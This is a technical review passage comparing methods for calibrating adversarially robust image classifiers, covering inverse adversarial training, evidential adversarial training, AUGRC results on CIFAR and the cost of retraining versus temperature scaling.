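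### Training on correct but doubtful pictures

Most robust networks need more confidence on clean pictures, not less. Inverse adversarial training, the method of Cheng and colleagues, tries to provide it. Their attacker searches within the budget for an alteration that minimises

−log p_y − (c / K) × Σₖ log pₖ

where p_y is the probability of the true class y. The first term favours a correct prediction, and the second favours equal probabilities for all classes. The minimum is at

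p_y = (1 + c/K) / (1 + c).

With ten classes and c = 5, the true class has a probability of 0.25 and each of the others 0.083, so the prediction is correct but has very little confidence. A larger c would lower the confidence further, but it would also shrink the true class's lead, and in practice more of the altered pictures would be misclassified. The network then trains on the altered pictures with their ordinary labels. A combined version also trains on standard PGD examples.

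With a budget of 0.03, the attack left the ordinary ResNet-18 it targeted with a confidence 69 points below its accuracy. But when Cheng and colleagues showed altered pictures to networks they had not attacked, confidence and accuracy never differed by more than about 7 points, and the networks were slightly over-confident. The attack therefore seems to create under-confidence in the network it targets more than it reveals a general problem with the pictures.

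Cheng and colleagues tested their training methods on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0.02 to 0.1. The combined version was about as robust to PGD as standard adversarial training, and the inverse attack lowered its confidence less. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training was among the most sensitive to the inverse attack, as expected, because it trains the network to have low confidence near every training image. The paper shows the comparisons only as graphs, and two tables meant to give the accuracies and confidences at a budget of 0.03 contain no numbers.

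The comparison leaves it unclear whether this is better calibration. It includes only perturbation budgets above zero, so it doesn't show whether the combined version is less under-confident on clean images. It also uses a signed ECE, like Ledda and colleagues', in which overconfidence and under-confidence can cancel out. Under PGD, Stutz and colleagues' method scores well on this measure, close to zero, because its confidence is minimal, whatever its accuracy.

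Any rise in confidence may also come simply from easier training pictures. Adversarial training fits confidence to the pictures in the training set, and a network classifies inverse examples correctly more often than PGD examples, so adding inverse examples should make it more confident. Adding clean pictures would do the same without a second attack, but Cheng and colleagues don't include that control.

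They don't include a temperature-scaled network either. Dividing the logits by 0.5 would raise the confidence on an ideal inverse example from 0.25 to 0.50. An attacker could then attack the rescaled network, so a fair test would repeat the attack after fitting the temperature.

### Learning how much evidence there is

Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) alongside their benchmark. The network outputs non-negative evidence eₖ for each class k instead of a logit. The values αₖ = eₖ + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. Its mean gives class k the probability αₖ / S, where S is the sum of all the αₖ. A larger S concentrates the distribution more tightly around this mean.

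With ten classes, evidence of 90 for one class and none for the others gives a confidence of 91/100, or 0.91. Evidence of 9 gives 10/19, or 0.53. A network therefore gives high confidence only when it has a lot of evidence for a class, and with no evidence it gives every class 0.1.

The training loss has two parts:

1. On clean pictures, the network minimises a log loss plus a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. The paper's main formula for the log loss reduces to −log(α_y / S), but its list of settings names a variant that averages −log of the true class's probability over the whole Dirichlet distribution. The variant also rewards the network for collecting more evidence when the mean stays the same.
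2. An attacker looks for the alteration that changes the values of log αₖ the most, and the network minimises that change. This part has a weight of 20.

The softmax of the values log αₖ is the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, so these values act as logits, and one could fit a temperature to an EV-AT network in the usual way. Limiting how much an attacker can change these values protects both the class probabilities and the total evidence.

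Sournac and colleagues trained EV-AT and six other methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two architectures, four kinds of data augmentation and three random starts for each combination. Their main measure, AUGRC, combines accuracy with the ranking of predictions. It considers every possible share of pictures that the network could accept, starting with the most certain, and averages the number of accepted errors as a fraction of all pictures. Lower values are better. These are the results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation:

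| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, AutoAttack | AUGRC, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 85.11% | 51.63% | 0.868 | 0.975 | 7.56% |
| TRADES | 84.53% | 52.92% | 0.799 | 0.930 | 8.32% |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 56.18% | 0.814 | 0.932 | 7.38% |
| EV-AT | 88.16% | 55.38% | 0.857 | 0.970 | 6.45% |

IKL-AT is related to TRADES but measures the difference between clean and attacked outputs differently. Both methods are more robust than standard adversarial training but have a lower AUROC. EV-AT recovers most of the lost AUROC and has the lowest AUGRC.

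### Accuracy or better ranking?

AUGRC can fall because a network makes fewer errors, because it ranks them better, or both. An accepted error counts from the point at which the network accepts it, so AUGRC equals the error rate multiplied by the average share of pictures that are less certain than an error. With accuracy A, this gives

AUGRC = (1 − A) × [A × (1 − AUROC) + (1 − A) / 2].

The formula reproduces the published values and can separate the effect of accuracy from that of AUROC. If EV-AT kept its accuracy but had the AUROCs of standard adversarial training, its average AUGRC would be 6.33%, slightly better than its actual 6.45%. Its advantage over standard adversarial training in this table therefore comes entirely from accuracy. Standard adversarial training also has the higher AUROC, averaged over clean and attacked pictures, with two of the other three kinds of augmentation.

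EV-AT does improve the ranking compared with TRADES and IKL-AT. The evidential loss seems to be responsible. In an experiment with another kind of augmentation, AugMix, replacing this loss with the ordinary log loss lowered the clean AUROC from 0.836 to 0.799 and the AUROC under AutoAttack from 0.959 to 0.931. The full method also uses adversarial weight perturbation, which makes small harmful changes to the network's weights during training so that it learns to tolerate them. Leaving this out reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.15% to 49.97% but hardly affected the AUROCs.

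The AUROCs under AutoAttack are probably too high, because AutoAttack may return the original image when it fails to cause a misclassification. The benchmark's results under 100-step PGD suggest that this affects the scores. With Cutout augmentation, standard adversarial training has an AUGRC of 12.20% under AutoAttack but 15.54% under PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack.

For the PGD comparison, Sournac and colleagues used entropy to rank every method's predictions. EV-AT's AUGRC was 13.14%, against 13.41% for the best alternative, TRADES with weight perturbation. If EV-AT's accuracy under PGD was about 60%, as its average over all augmentations implies, the formula gives an AUROC near 0.79. That is far below EV-AT's AUROC of 0.96 under AutoAttack with the same augmentation.

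EV-AT does not always perform best. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, IKL-AT had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (30.77% against 27.83%) and a better, lower average AUGRC (17.52% against 18.02%).

EV-AT's improvement in ranking over TRADES and IKL-AT should remain after rescaling. But the benchmark measures neither ECE nor average confidence, so it cannot show whether EV-AT reduces the under-confidence of robust networks.

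### Retraining or rescaling

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* measures both ECE and robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, its method has the highest accuracy of the methods compared and a lower ECE than the existing ones. This is encouraging, but higher accuracy alone can lower the ECE of an over-confident model. Comparing ECE after rescaling each model's confidence would be a stricter test.

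The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Hesse and colleagues compared three ordinary ImageNet ResNets with adversarially trained versions and found an average ECE of 0.27 for the ordinary networks and 0.09 for the robust ones. Their broader selection of models showed the opposite trend. An ECE as high as 0.27 may come largely from the overall level of confidence, which temperature scaling could correct.

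A temperature is also far cheaper than retraining. It needs only one pass over a few thousand pictures, and it works on a downloaded model. The training methods need the full training set and many hours of computation:

| Method | Network | Time per pass through CIFAR-10 | Time for 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 575 s | 32 hours |
| With Wu and colleagues' softer targets | WideResNet-34-10 | 610 s | 34 hours |
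| TRADES with weight perturbation | WideResNet-34-10 | 545 s | 30 hours |
| EV-AT | WideResNet-34-10 | 363 s | 20 hours |

The first two rows come from Wu and colleagues and the last two from Sournac and colleagues, so times are comparable only within each pair. Adversarial training itself takes most of the time. For someone who is about to train a robust network anyway, softer targets add about 6% to the training time here, and EV-AT is faster than TRADES with weight perturbation. Someone who already has a robust network would have to spend the whole training time to use either method.

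The other methods can add more training time. Combining standard and inverse adversarial training requires two attacks, which could nearly double the time if both run on every picture. Smoothing by vulnerability requires attacking the training pictures, and Qin and colleagues did not try the more accurate version on ImageNet because it required too much computation. None of these objectives slows the finished network, whereas an ensemble of three networks takes about three times as long to classify each picture.

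Retraining is therefore hard to justify if the only problem is the level of confidence. It makes more sense when the network also needs higher robust accuracy or confidence that better separates its errors from its correct predictions, and a temperature can still be fitted to the new network. Fitting a temperature to each network in Sournac and colleagues' benchmark, and measuring ECE before and after, would add very little time to training runs that take about 20 hours each.
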